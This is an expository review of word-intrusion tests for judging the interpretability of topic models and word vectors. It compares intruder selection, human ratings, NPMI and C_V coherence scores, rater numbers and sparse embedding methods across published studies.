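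A rare intruder raises the score, and a rare top word can lower it. Wohlgenannt and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of their word2vec programs. It was right about 93% of the time when it picked a word that occurred more than 500 times in the books, but only about half the time when it picked one that occurred 100 times or fewer. Programs learn poor vectors for rare words, so a rare word can look out of place when it isn't. Matching the intruder's frequency to that of the top words removes rarity as a clue, but it doesn't control distance in meaning, because words as unrelated as "pine" and "jealousy" could be equally common.

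Part of speech is another clue. "Drew" and "flees" are verbs in lists made up mostly of nouns, so a rater could reject them without thinking about the theme. In the 2018 study, one random list contained maps, resource, visual, manifestation and seem, with "can" as the intruder. The list had no theme, but its precision was close to the median for lists that Morstatter and Liu had designed to be easy to interpret, because the raters converged on "can" and "seem". Telling raters to ignore grammar may help, but choosing a noun as the intruder is safer when the top words are nouns.

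Spelling can also give the answer away. One question about the fantasy novels consists of "narrow sea", "jade sea", "castle black" and "salt sea", so a person could answer it without having read them. But raters don't always spot an odd-looking word. They did badly on a news topic with the words "news", "state", "network", "april" and "day", even though the intruder was "bigeast.com".

An intruder from a related topic lowers the score. Chang and colleagues suspected that this had happened to the correlated topic model, and Morstatter and Liu's 2018 study offers some support. As another kind of control, Morstatter and Liu made lists entirely from words typical of one field, either sport or the social sciences and humanities. They expected these lists to score higher than LDA topics on model precision, but the lists scored lower. They think this was probably because the intruders came from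 the same field as the other words. The words in each list may also have been less closely related than intended, since words typical of the social sciences and humanities could come from economics, law or archaeology.

Some researchers choose near intruders on purpose. *Topic representation* (2018) includes a test that takes intruders from the words ranked 11th to 100th in the same topic and uses a program to look for them. This is a demanding way to compare different lists of top words for one topic. It could mislead as a measure of coherence, because the intruder would be nearly impossible to find if the topic's top hundred words all fit its theme.

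The experimenter also chooses which words to show from a topic, and this choice alone can make the topic easier to interpret. Airoldi and Bischof (2012), in *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content*, argue that a good top word should be exclusive to its topic as well as frequent in it. They define exclusivity as the word's rate of use in the topic divided by the sum of its rates in a set of comparison topics. They then rank all the words on both properties and take the harmonic mean of the two ranks, which is low if either rank is low. A word at the 90th percentile for frequency and the 10th for exclusivity scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. In a randomised experiment on Mechanical Turk, they found that lists chosen this way were more interpretable than lists chosen by frequency alone.

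Because the result depends on the intruder's distance from the topic, each topic could be tested with several intruders at graded distances. Raters could see the five trees with "jealousy", "kettle", "tulip" or "pine", with different raters for each version so that nobody sees the same trees twice. They would probably find every intruder except "pine". With the household objects, they might find "jealousy" but miss another object, such as "kettle". The distance at which raters begin to fail would measure the closeness of a topic's words better than a single score can. However, four intruders per topic require four times as many answers, and someone has to grade the intruders by distance.

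### When a random intruder is good enough

There are good reasons to keep the random intruder when comparing models. It takes almost no effort to produce, it needs no experts, and the experimenter can't favour a model by giving it easier questions. Some topics will get an easier intruder than others, but these differences largely average out over 50 or 100 topics. If the intruders are equally difficult on average for every model, the model with the higher average precision probably has the more coherent topics. A score would still mean little on its own, because a precision of 0.8 in one study could be worse than 0.7 in another.

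Using the same rule for every model doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, because the rule draws each model's intruders from that model's own topics. Averaging over more topics won't help if one model's intruders are systematically harder. This can happen when one model produces many more related topics than another, or when researchers prepare the text differently for each model. A model that still has web addresses and verbs in its vocabulary, for example, will supply some very easy intruders.

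Comparisons between different numbers of topics carry a similar risk. Suppose a tenth of a model's topics are about sport, however many topics it has. With 10 topics there is only one sports topic, so its intruder can never come from another sports topic. With 50 topics there are five, and for each of them about 8% of the other topics are also about sport. With 150 topics, this share is about 9%. The test would therefore get harder between 10 and 50 topics even if every topic were equally coherent, but this could explain very little of a fall in scores between 50 and 150, the range that Chang and colleagues studied.

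Researchers can deal with much of this by drawing the intruders for all models from one shared pool and matching them for frequency, part of speech and average distance from the top words. Matching for distance requires a measure of similarity, such as word vectors, and any blind spots in that measure carry over to the test.

Even if every model is tested with equally difficult intruders, the results may not settle which model is best. Wohlgenannt and colleagues tested nine programs on the same questions, and the ranking changed with the level of difficulty. The fastText program in the table ranked first on the hardest intruders and eighth on the medium ones. GloVe ranked last on the fairly hard intruders and second on the medium ones. If topic models behave the same way, the model that does best with distant intruders could do worse than others with near ones. A researcher who needs topics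 that separate two related fields should therefore test them with near intruders.

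## Intrusion scores compared with ratings and co-occurrence measures

Finding an intruder is an indirect way to judge whether words belong together. Researchers can also ask people directly, or have a computer count how often the words occur near each other in a large body of text. Counting is by far the cheapest method and has largely replaced the other two in research on new topic models. Researchers justify it by its correlation with human judgments, but published correlations range from less than 0.1 to 0.98, depending on what the studies compare.

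### Asking people for a rating

In direct rating, people see a topic's top words without an intruder and score how well the words fit together, usually on a scale from 1 to 3. Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, asked nine people to rate 237 LDA topics from news articles and books. A score of 3 meant "useful" and 1 meant "useless". One sign of a useful topic was that the rater could easily think of a short label. All nine gave the top score to a topic that began with "space", "earth", "moon" and "science", and the bottom score to one that began with "king", "bond", "berry" and "bill".

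Ratings avoid the risk of a badly chosen intruder, but they depend on each person's standards. There is no right answer to check them against, and one person may give a topic a 2 where another gives it a 3. Even so, the nine raters agreed fairly well. When Newman and colleagues compared each rater's scores with the average of the other eight, the rank correlation was 0.73 for the news topics and 0.78 for the books.

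Ratings also depend on the instructions. Hoyle and colleagues asked raters how related the words were, and told them that nine words about art plus "fossils" should still count as "very related". A topic can therefore get the top rating with one word that doesn't fit. In an intrusion test, most raters might pick that word as the intruder.

### Counting how often words occur together

Newman and colleagues also tried fifteen automatic scores, using WordNet, Wikipedia and Google searches, to see which came closest to the ratings. The most consistent score was based on how often each pair of top words appeared together within a ten-word window across all of Wikipedia. It had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the average ratings for both news and books, so it agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

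This score is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Most later work uses a normalised version, NPMI:

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of windows that contain word $a$, and $P(a,b)$ is the share that contain both words. Suppose "hurricane" appears in 1% of windows, "storm" in 2%, and both together in 0.2%. If the words were unrelated, both would appear in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of windows, so they occur together ten times as often as expected by chance. Using natural logarithms, log 10 is 2.30 and −log 0.002 is 6.21, so the NPMI is 2.30 / 6.21, or about 0.37. Two words that only occur together have an NPMI of 1, unrelated words have 0, and the value approaches −1 for words that never occur together. A topic's score is the average over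 all pairs of its top words.

Normalising PMI removes its bias towards rare words. If two words always occur together, their PMI is 6.9 when they appear in one window in a thousand but only 2.3 when they appear in one in ten. Their NPMI is 1 in both cases. Lau and colleagues found this bias in real topics. Raters gave full marks both to "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" and to the much more common words "album, band, music, release, song". On a scale from 0 to 1, the two topics had similar NPMI scores (0.59 and 0.56), but their PMI scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

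Anyone who computes NPMI has to choose a reference corpus, the text in which to count words. "Bedroom" and "broker" often occur together in a newspaper with property listings but probably not in an encyclopedia. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) recommends a large outside corpus, which makes scores from different collections easier to compare. An outside corpus often brings NPMI closer to human ratings, but not always. *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures* (Röder, Both and Hinneburg, 2015) compared NPMI with ratings of topics from internet newsgroups. The correlation was 0.49 when words were counted in the newsgroups themselves and 0.78 when they were counted in Wikipedia. For topics from genomics articles, however, the correlation was slightly higher with the articles themselves than with Wikipedia (0.63 against 0.59).

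Co-occurrence measures also depend on the width of the window. A ten-word window captures words that occur in the same phrase or sentence, but can miss words on the same subject that rarely appear close together. A window as wide as the document counts the first and last words of a long article as occurring together. Röder and colleagues found that NPMI agreed best with ratings when the window was wider than about 50 words.

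The user must also decide how many top words to include. Five words make 10 pairs and ten words make 45, so a single odd pair matters much less in the longer list. The average correlation between NPMI and ratings was 0.73 in the three collections where raters saw ten words and 0.58 in the three where they saw five. But the collections and raters also differed, so list length may not be the only reason for the gap.

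Such choices make scores from different papers hard to compare, especially when the papers don't report the choices. Hoyle and colleagues found that about three in four papers on neural topic models didn't state the reference corpus. Several computed NPMI with a window as wide as the document, a version that nobody had compared with human judgments.

### C_V, a popular alternative

NPMI can fail to detect that two words are related if they rarely occur together. Röder and colleagues give the example of two competing car brands. Few documents mention both, but each brand often occurs near "road" and "speed". A score could therefore measure whether two words occur near the same other words.

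To find such a score, they tested 237,912 combinations of methods and settings against human ratings from six sets of topics. They called the best-performing combination C_V. To calculate it, a program slides a 110-word window over the reference corpus and makes a vector for each top word, which is a list of the word's NPMI values with every top word, including itself. The program then adds up the vectors and measures the cosine between each word's vector and the total. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. C_V is the average of these cosines.

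Suppose a topic's top words are "Toyota", "Honda", "road" and "speed", and every pair has an NPMI of 0.4 except the two brands, which have 0. The average NPMI is 0.33, compared with 0.40 if the two brands also had an NPMI of 0.4. C_V falls much less, from 0.90 to 0.85, because the two brands have similar links to "road" and "speed".

With Wikipedia as the reference corpus, C_V had an average correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, compared with 0.65 for NPMI. C_V was the best of more than 200,000 candidates, so luck probably raised its score a little. Röder and colleagues showed that C_V or a close variant still ranked first when they left out any one of the six sets, so no single unusual set explains the result. They didn't test it on new topics in this check.

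Palmetto, the same researchers' online tool for computing these scores, now warns users against C_V because of "known issues". The warning gives no details, but one problem follows from the formula. Ten words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts have a C_V of 0.32. Ten words that each appear in 1% of windows but never occur together have a C_V of 0.71, because each has the same pattern of not occurring with the others. A large corpus would hardly ever produce such an extreme case, but the example shows that a high C_V doesn't always mean that words are associated.

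*Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023) reports a similar failure in practice. The topic model Top2Vec produced what the paper calls "trash topics" from newsgroup messages, and C_V gave some of them its highest scores.

### Single topics and whole models

Lau and colleagues did the most influential work on whether these substitutes agree with intrusion scores. They reused the topics and answers from the 2009 experiment, removed the intruders, and collected about eight ratings of each topic.

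They also wrote a program to do the intrusion test. For each of the six words, it calculates how strongly the word is associated with the other five, using PMI and two measures based on conditional probability. A ranking algorithm learns to weight these scores and picks the word most likely to be the intruder. It needs no human answers for training, because the experimenter already knows which word is the intruder.

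The middle column of the table gives correlations between averages for whole models, and the last column gives correlations between scores for individual topics. Some are ranges because the researchers tried different reference corpora and two versions of the program.

| Scores compared | Whole models | Single topics |
|---|---|---|
| Program's and people's intrusion scores | 0.75–0.95 | 0.55–0.65 |
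| People's ratings and people's intrusion scores | 0.90–0.92 | 0.64–0.67 |
| NPMI and people's ratings | 0.84–0.98 | 0.64–0.74 |
| NPMI and people's intrusion scores | 0.76–0.93 | 0.56–0.63 |

The program did best on whole models when its reference corpus matched the topics. Using PMI, it reached 0.95 for Wikipedia topics with Wikipedia counts and 0.91 for news topics with news counts.

Correlations are higher for whole models than for single topics because averaging removes much of the noise. Suppose the models' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each measure has independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 per topic. For single topics, the correlation between the two measures is only 0.1, because the errors are much larger than the differences between models. If each model has 100 topics, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the errors to 0.03, and the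 correlation rises to 0.92. A score can therefore rank models well even if it is almost useless for judging a single topic.

The high correlations for whole models are less certain than they look, because each collection had only nine models. Even if the nine were independent, a correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.98. They were not independent, since they came from three methods, each used with three numbers of topics. If a larger number of topics lowers both scores, that alone would produce some of the correlation.

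For single topics, Lau and colleagues compared the program with how well people agreed with each other. They collected about twelve more intrusion answers for each of 600 topics, split each topic's raters into two random groups, and correlated the two groups' scores. The correlation was 0.74 for Wikipedia and 0.77 for news, compared with about 0.6 for the program.

Comparing the program's correlation of 0.6 with the 0.75 between two groups of people understates how far the program was from the best possible result. Random error in both groups' scores lowers the 0.75, but a perfect program's scores would have no such error. By the usual formula, a perfect program's correlation with one group's scores could reach the square root of 0.75, or about 0.87.

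Lau and colleagues also concluded that computers had matched people at rating topics but not at finding intruders. Part of this apparent difference comes from their using a different standard for each task. For ratings, they compared the automatic scores with how well a single rater agreed with all the others (about 0.63). For intrusion, they used how well two groups of raters agreed, which is harder to match because a group's average is steadier than one person's answer.

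The two human tests agreed on whole models but only moderately on single topics. Some of the disagreement is noise. Judging by how well the raters agreed, the scores' reliabilities are roughly 0.75 for intrusion and 0.9 for ratings. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of these reliabilities, a standard correction for noise, raises the correlation from about 0.65 to about 0.8. Ratings and intrusion scores therefore seem to measure largely, but not exactly, the same thing.

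The topics where ratings and intrusion scores differed most help explain the other differences. One list contained business, company, corporation, cluster, loch and shareholder. Raters gave the topic 0.94 out of 1 for coherence, but only a quarter of people found the intruder because many picked "loch", one of the topic's own words. Another topic, about music, got a perfect rating, but only 63% of people found its intruder, "singer". Conversely, a topic rated only 0.14 had an intruder that everyone found, much as people would spot "jealousy" among household objects. Its list was choice, count, give, i.e., simply and unionist.

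### When the models changed

The 2014 correlations came from LDA and two similar models. Researchers then built topic models from neural networks and kept using NPMI to show that their topics were better. Hoyle and colleagues examined forty papers on such models. All forty claimed more coherent topics, but none had asked people to evaluate them systematically.

Researchers had reason to suspect that the old correlations might not hold for neural models, which can produce very different topics, some with NPMI scores well above those in the earlier studies. Many of these models also use word vectors, which programs learn from how words occur together, so their topics could score well on NPMI without telling a reader much about the collection.

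Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. One, the embedded topic model (ETM), uses word vectors. The other, D-VAE, is closer to LDA in structure but doesn't require a topic's word weights to form a probability distribution. For each model on each collection, they tried 164 settings, kept the one with the highest NPMI, and asked people to rate the topics and find intruders.

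D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI, followed by LDA. The differences in human judgments were much smaller. D-VAE scored higher than LDA on intrusion but lower on ratings, and all three models had average intrusion scores between 0.7 and 0.8. The suspicion about word vectors doesn't explain this result, since ETM, the model that used them, had the lowest NPMI.

For single topics, the rank correlations between automatic scores and human judgments ranged from 0.17 to 0.48 across NPMI and C_V, both human tasks and several reference corpora. The lowest values came from counting words in a small held-out part of the collection. With Wikipedia as the reference, the range was 0.34 to 0.48, still lower than most of the 2014 figures for single topics. One reason may be that the researchers had already chosen the best settings for each model, which probably left few terrible topics. A correlation tends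 to shrink when most of the items are of similar quality.

Hoyle and colleagues estimated how often a model with a better automatic score, such as a higher NPMI, fails to be better by human judgment. They repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics from the 150 they had for each collection and treated the sets as two models. They then checked whether a significant difference in the automatic score came with a meaningful difference in the human scores. In the best case, which used C_V and ratings, 19% of the significant differences came without a meaningful difference in the ratings. When they used intrusion scores as the standard, the best figure was 30%, and some versions of NPMI were wrong nearly half the time. These percentages are shares of the significant differences, not of all comparisons, but significant differences are what papers normally report.

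Automatic scores also missed differences that people saw. In the same best case, people saw a difference in 36% of the comparisons where C_V showed none.

### How many raters a comparison needs

Human scores can also miss real differences if there are too few raters. Hoyle and colleagues used a simulation to find out how many raters they needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference between two models at the usual 5% significance level. Each model had 50 topics, but one had four fewer coherent topics than the other. Each rater had an 85% chance of finding the intruder in a coherent topic and a one-in-six chance in an incoherent one.

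The paper's main text gives a minimum of fifteen raters per topic for both tasks, but the appendix gives fifteen for ratings and twenty-five for intrusion. The higher figure fits the simulation better. Under the same assumptions, fifteen raters would detect the difference in intrusion scores about three times in four, and eight raters, the number in the 2009 study, would detect it slightly less than half the time. The paper's intrusion scores for individual topics all match fractions with a denominator of 26, so that task probably used about 26 raters.

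Intrusion tests need more raters than direct ratings do because each intrusion answer is only right or wrong, while a three-point rating carries more information. Adding raters reduces random error, but it can't correct for a badly chosen intruder or a topic that the raters don't understand.

### Words that raters don't know

Some of the disagreement between people and NPMI came from unfamiliar words. When Hoyle and colleagues asked raters whether they knew the words in each topic, the raters said yes more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only about 70% of the time for D-VAE. Topics with less familiar words tended to have higher automatic scores (a correlation of −0.29). This makes sense because obscure technical words appear in few places, often together.

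The fungus topic with "basidia" and "hyphae", for example, had a very high NPMI of 0.46. People who knew the words gave it an average rating of 2.6 out of 3, while those who didn't gave it 2.1. When the researchers removed answers from people unfamiliar with a topic's words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially and most of the correlations improved, with the highest reaching 0.59. Even in the best case, about one in six of the claimed differences had no matching difference in the human scores.

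Raters sometimes miss the intruder even when they know the words. In a topic from property listings, which had familiar words such as "bedroom" and "taxes", only 23% of raters found the intruder, and the topic's average rating was 2.0. Its NPMI was fairly high, at 0.30, because the words do occur together in the newspaper. Only 23% also found the intruder in a topic from death notices, which included condolences, mourns, heartfelt, esteemed and "board of directors", but its average rating was 2.6. Raters could see what this topic was about but not which word didn't belong, possibly because "board of directors" looked more out of place than the intruder did.

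NPMI also underrates some topics that people find easy. Every rater found the intruder in a topic with words such as city, mayor, state, governor and county, but its NPMI was only 0.09. These words are so common that they appear in many contexts, and they can be related without appearing within ten words of each other.

### A test on philosophy of science

Specialised collections are harder for both methods because the text is full of technical terms and few people can judge the topics. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* compared six kinds of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. The raters were ten philosophy students with training in the subject. Five did the intrusion test, giving 1,650 answers to 330 questions, and the other five did a new task called topic word mixing.

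Each intrusion question had five words, so a rater who guessed would be right 20% of the time. In the mixing task, raters saw eight words and had to decide whether they came from one topic or two. Half the questions used the top eight words of a single topic. The others combined the top four words from each of two topics that were among the most similar in the model. Four words in each question were in bold. In mixed questions, the bold words all came from one topic, so raters didn't have to work out the groups. In single-topic questions, the bold words were chosen at random.

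The mixing task tests whether a model's topics are distinct from each other. Researchers usually measure this with topic diversity, the number of unique words across all the topics' top-word lists divided by the total length of the lists. But two topics can share no words and still be about the same thing, for example if one lists "doctor" and "illness" and the other "physician" and "disease". These two would get the maximum diversity score, but raters would probably see a mixture of them as one topic.

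The table shows each method's range of C_V scores for models with about 10, 25 and 50 topics, followed by its rank on three measures.

| Method | C_V | Rank by C_V | Rank by intrusion | Rank by mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72–0.80 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| CFMF | 0.69–0.72 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| CFMF-emb | 0.67–0.70 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| NMF | 0.59–0.67 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| BERTopic | 0.52–0.62 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
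| LDA | 0.47–0.55 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Top2Vec had the highest C_V at every size but the lowest intrusion accuracy, 0.693. BERTopic had the second-lowest C_V and the highest accuracy, 0.900. Both methods turn documents into vectors and group similar ones. As a topic's top words, Top2Vec takes those whose vectors are closest to the centre of the group, while BERTopic takes words that are common in the group and less common elsewhere.

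Across the six methods, the rank correlation between C_V and intrusion accuracy is −0.6. Six methods are too few to show that C_V generally ranks models in the wrong order, but here the model with the highest C_V score had the lowest intrusion accuracy.

The individual models' scores had wide confidence intervals. A model with ten topics had only ten intrusion questions, each answered by five people. LDA did better with 54 topics than with 10, but this could easily be chance. The gap between BERTopic and Top2Vec is less likely to be chance because each method had about 55 questions across its three sizes. Even if the five raters agreed on every question, so that each question counted only once, the gap would be nearly three standard errors.

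Differences in the intruders don't explain it either. The researchers used word vectors to measure how similar each intruder was to the topic's top words. More similar intruders were harder to find, but the correlation with accuracy was only −0.145, so similarity accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Top2Vec and BERTopic seem to have had relatively easy intruders. Adjusting for similarity lowered BERTopic's accuracy by 1.35 percentage points and didn't change the order of the six methods. The adjustment depends on the quality of the vectors, which came from the same language model that BERTopic and CFMF-emb used to represent documents.

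Top2Vec also did best at word mixing, scoring 0.800, where 1 means every answer was right. Its topics shared almost no top words, with diversity scores of 0.98 to 1.00. The topics were therefore easy to tell apart, but their top words didn't seem to belong together as clearly as those of other models.

The mixing results are less reliable than the intrusion results. The raters gave the same answer 77% of the time, but with only two possible answers, people often agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.270 for mixing, compared with 0.688 for intrusion. Mixing scores may also be hard to interpret because they partly depend on coherence. If a single topic's words have little in common, raters may say that they come from two topics, and the model will lose points even if all its topics are distinct.

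### What can replace an intrusion test

Direct ratings are a reasonable substitute for comparing whole models when the differences are large. They correlated at about 0.9 with intrusion scores across the 2009 models, and they need fewer raters. They can't decide between models that are close in quality, because the two measures can disagree. When Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with D-VAE, LDA scored higher on ratings and D-VAE scored higher on intrusion. For single topics, the choice should depend on what the list is for. A historian who only needs a label can ignore a stray "loch", so a rating is enough. If a program will use every word in the list to search an archive, the stray word matters, and an intrusion test is more likely to reveal it.

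NPMI is good enough for discarding the worst topics or choosing settings for a familiar kind of model on general text, where a mistake does little harm. The evidence doesn't justify using it to claim that a new kind of model produces more coherent topics, as most of the forty papers did. C_V doesn't solve this problem, because although it did better than NPMI in some comparisons, it failed badly on the philosophy articles.

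Researchers still report co-occurrence scores despite knowing their limits. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) reports NPMI, C_V and an older co-occurrence score. It also uses a newer automatic method, in which a language model does the ratings and intrusion tests in place of people. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) argues that evaluation should start from what people want topics for, such as sorting documents into categories for social research.

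Human tests are also cheaper than people often assume. Hoyle and colleagues compared three models on two collections, using both ratings and intrusion tests, and spent $2,084.91 on all their surveys, including a pilot study. Researchers can usually afford to run such tests when they want to claim that a new model's topics make more sense to people.

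## Intrusion tests on word vectors and choice tests on vision networks

In 2012 Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell brought the intrusion test from topic models to word vectors. Their method, non-negative sparse embedding, compresses a table of how often words occur together into vectors with 1,000 dimensions. They wanted each dimension to stand for a single theme, and used the test to check whether people could recognize the theme.

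The method allows no negative values and pushes most values to zero. Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022), in *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, trace later interpretable vectors back to these constraints. *SPINE* gives a psychological reason for them: people usually describe something by listing a few properties it has. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges and erratic weather, but not its lack of a Statue of Liberty.

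### Finding an intruder for a dimension

The experimenter usually ranks the vocabulary by value on one dimension, takes the top four words and adds an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking. As in the original test, the intruder shouldn't just be a rare word, so it must also be in the top 10% on some other dimension. Picking one of the five words at random is right 20% of the time.

One list in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) contains "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity". The intruder is "identity", which isn't obvious because the other words look more like two pairs than a group of four.

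The kind of words in the bottom half depends on the vectors. In ordinary word vectors, the values run from negative to positive, so the lowest words could have a theme of their own. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) tested the two ends separately. It used independent component analysis, which looks for new axes along which the words' values are as statistically independent as possible. Three annotators found the intruder more often for these axes than for the original word2vec dimensions, but usually only one end of an axis made sense. In non-negative sparse vectors, most words have a value of zero on a given dimension, so the bottom half is a collection of words to which the dimension doesn't apply.

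### Dense and sparse vectors

Faruqui and colleagues rewrote each existing word vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, a technique known as sparse coding. They minimised almost the same quantity as a sparse autoencoder, but solved for the values directly instead of training an encoder to produce them. The GloVe vectors, for example, went from 300 dimensions to 3,000, with 91% of the values at zero.

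They did this for four kinds of word vector. For each kind, they tested the 25 dimensions on which words varied most, before and after sparse coding. Three judges answered 100 questions for each condition, and their average accuracy rose from 57% to 71%. The paper's text describes these figures as agreement between the judges, but its table shows that they are accuracies. Agreement rose less, from 70% to 77%, and Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.45. If each question counts only once, the gain in accuracy is about two standard errors. This is fairly good evidence that sparse coding helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

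*SPINE* ran a much larger experiment. SPINE is a sparse autoencoder that turns each word vector into 1,000 values between 0 and 1. The experiment tested 300 dimensions from each of six sets of vectors: GloVe, word2vec, and the versions of each made by sparse coding and by SPINE. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each question, giving 5,400 answers. The table also includes a later study, *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020), which tested sparse coding on a third kind of vector, fastText.

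| Study | Original vectors | Accuracy on the originals | After sparse coding | After SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Four kinds | 57% | 71% | – |
| *SPINE* | GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| *SPINE* | word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |
| Templeton | fastText | 31% | 77% | – |

All three studies found that sparse vectors were easier to interpret than the originals, but the size of the improvement varied widely. Scores for the same sparse coding method ranged from 28% to 77%.

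Several differences in design could explain this. The SPINE researchers limited sparse coding to 1,000 dimensions to match SPINE, while Templeton used 3,000. The SPINE researchers also report that SPINE became easier to interpret with 2,000 or more dimensions, so the limit may have hurt sparse coding. They chose SPINE's settings partly with the automatic coherence measure of Lau and colleagues, but for sparse coding they kept the recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for performance on word similarity. SPINE may well be the better method, but this comparison favoured it.

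The choice of dimensions matters too. Faruqui and colleagues picked those with the highest variance, while the other two studies sampled at random. This difference may partly explain why ordinary vectors scored 57% in their study and close to chance in *SPINE*.

### What a majority vote hides

For each question, *SPINE* used the answer that at least two of the three workers chose, or one of their answers at random if all three disagreed. Voting can raise a score. If each worker has a 60% chance of finding the intruder on every dimension, and wrong answers are spread evenly, the vote will be right 72% of the time. But if some dimensions are obvious to everyone and people can only guess on the rest, voting changes nothing on average. SPINE's 75% could therefore correspond to a lower average accuracy per worker, and it isn't directly comparable with the 71% that Faruqui and colleagues report.

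For the original GloVe dimensions, at least two of the three workers agreed on 76% of the questions, and all three agreed on 22%. Random guessing among the five words would give 52% and 4%. The final answers were right only 23% of the time, so on more than half of the questions at least two workers agreed on a word that wasn't the intruder.

One GloVe dimension shows how this could happen. Its top words are "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational". Many people would probably pick "kashmir", the only place name, whatever the intruder was. Agreement between raters is therefore poor evidence of coherence unless they agree on the actual intruder.

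*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* objects that the test shows only whether each dimension is interpretable, not how interpretable it is. This criticism is fair when three people vote on one intruder, but more raters or several intruders per dimension would give a graded score. The paper instead measures how well a dimension's highest- and lowest-scoring words match predefined word categories. This gives a graded score without raters, but it can detect only themes that the categories already cover.

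### Naming the theme

Templeton built word vectors whose dimensions are named in advance, so nobody has to make up a label for each dimension after reading its top words. The dimensions are the fastText vectors of 3,000 ordinary words, plus a few directions for grammatical properties such as being plural. The method represents every other word as a combination of these. "Carbon", for example, is 0.79 times "nitrogen" plus 0.3 times "fossil", along with smaller amounts of other words, such as "wood", and some grammatical terms.

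This made possible a new experiment in which some raters saw the usual five words and others saw the same kind of list with the dimension's name as a hint. One list with the hint "ant" contained "beetle", "insect", "devote", "bee" and "ants". Accuracy was 80% without hints and 84% with them. If hints had no effect, a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time (p = 0.040). The evidence is weaker still if the calculation treated the three answers to each question as independent.

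Without a hint, a rater has to work out what four of the words have in common while a fifth misleads. A hint names the theme, so the rater only has to judge which word fits it least well. A person can fail at the first task and still succeed at the second. For example, a hint such as "homes for sale" might have helped many of the raters who missed the intruder in the property-listings topic. If so, the low score would mean that the topic's theme was hard to guess, not that it had no theme.

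In Templeton's experiment, hints removed only about a fifth of the errors. Most of the remaining errors must have other causes, such as words that don't fit the dimension or a name that describes it badly. The dimension called "shall" has "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby" as its top words. A reader would immediately recognize these as formal, old-fashioned words, and the name adds little. The name "wonder" is worse, because its dimension represents words such as "how" and "why".

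A hint can also connect words that otherwise seem unrelated. Few people would see "picnic", "colony", "farm" and "antenna" as a group, but anyone given the hint "ant" could link all four to it and pick out "devote" as the intruder. High accuracy with hints therefore shows that the label fits the words, but not that raters would have noticed a theme without it. An experimenter could measure how much the label affects accuracy by giving some raters the name of a different dimension, but Templeton didn't include this control.

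The experiment also gives little reason to prefer named dimensions when raters can't see the names. Without hints, Templeton's vectors scored 80% and ordinary sparse coding scored 77%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The intruders may have been easier or harder to spot than usual, because they only had to be in the bottom half of the tested dimension and didn't need a high value on another.

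### A larger vocabulary and more ways to answer

Prouteau and colleagues tested SPINE on French news articles with a vocabulary of 323,000 words, up from 15,000 in the original study. They compared it with two versions of their own method, SINr, which finds groups of words that often occur together and uses each group as a dimension. SINr-1 had 22,807 dimensions and SINr-2 had 4,708.

Each question had three top words and an intruder, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The raters were 19 master's students in language processing, who gave 1,881 answers on 200 dimensions from each model. They could choose one word, mark two as possible intruders, or indicate that all the words belonged together or that none did. The table shows how often they gave each kind of answer.

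| Answer | SPINE | SINr-1 | SINr-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, and right | 36% | 31% | 35% |
| Unsure between the intruder and another word | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| All the words belong together | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Sure, but wrong | 14% | 18% | 12% |
| Unsure between two wrong words | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| No connection between any of the words | 19% | 14% | 15% |

Part of the gap between SPINE's 36% and the 75% in the original study comes from how raters could answer. If every rater had been forced to choose one word, those who hesitated between the intruder and another word would have been right about half the time, and those who saw no difference between the words a quarter of the time. Accuracy would then have been about 51% for SPINE, 47% for SINr-1 and 52% for SINr-2. After correction for guessing, SPINE's score would be 0.35, still about half of the 0.69 in the original study.

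Prouteau and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the format and, above all, to the larger vocabulary, which includes many uncommon words. This is plausible, but other differences may also have contributed. Readers saw three top words instead of four, which gave them less evidence of a theme, and there was no majority vote. The French vectors were trained on 330 million words of text, while Google's word2vec vectors, which the original study used, were trained on about 100 billion. An experiment that changed only vocabulary size would show how much of the drop it explains.

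The extra answers are useful because a forced choice would treat "all the words belong together" as a guess, though it may mean that the theme is clear and the intruder happens to fit it. Raters gave this answer most often for SINr-1, which has so many dimensions that some probably covered nearly the same theme, so a word from one could easily fit another. But raters agreed less (Fleiss' kappa was 0.23), partly because they had more answers to choose from.

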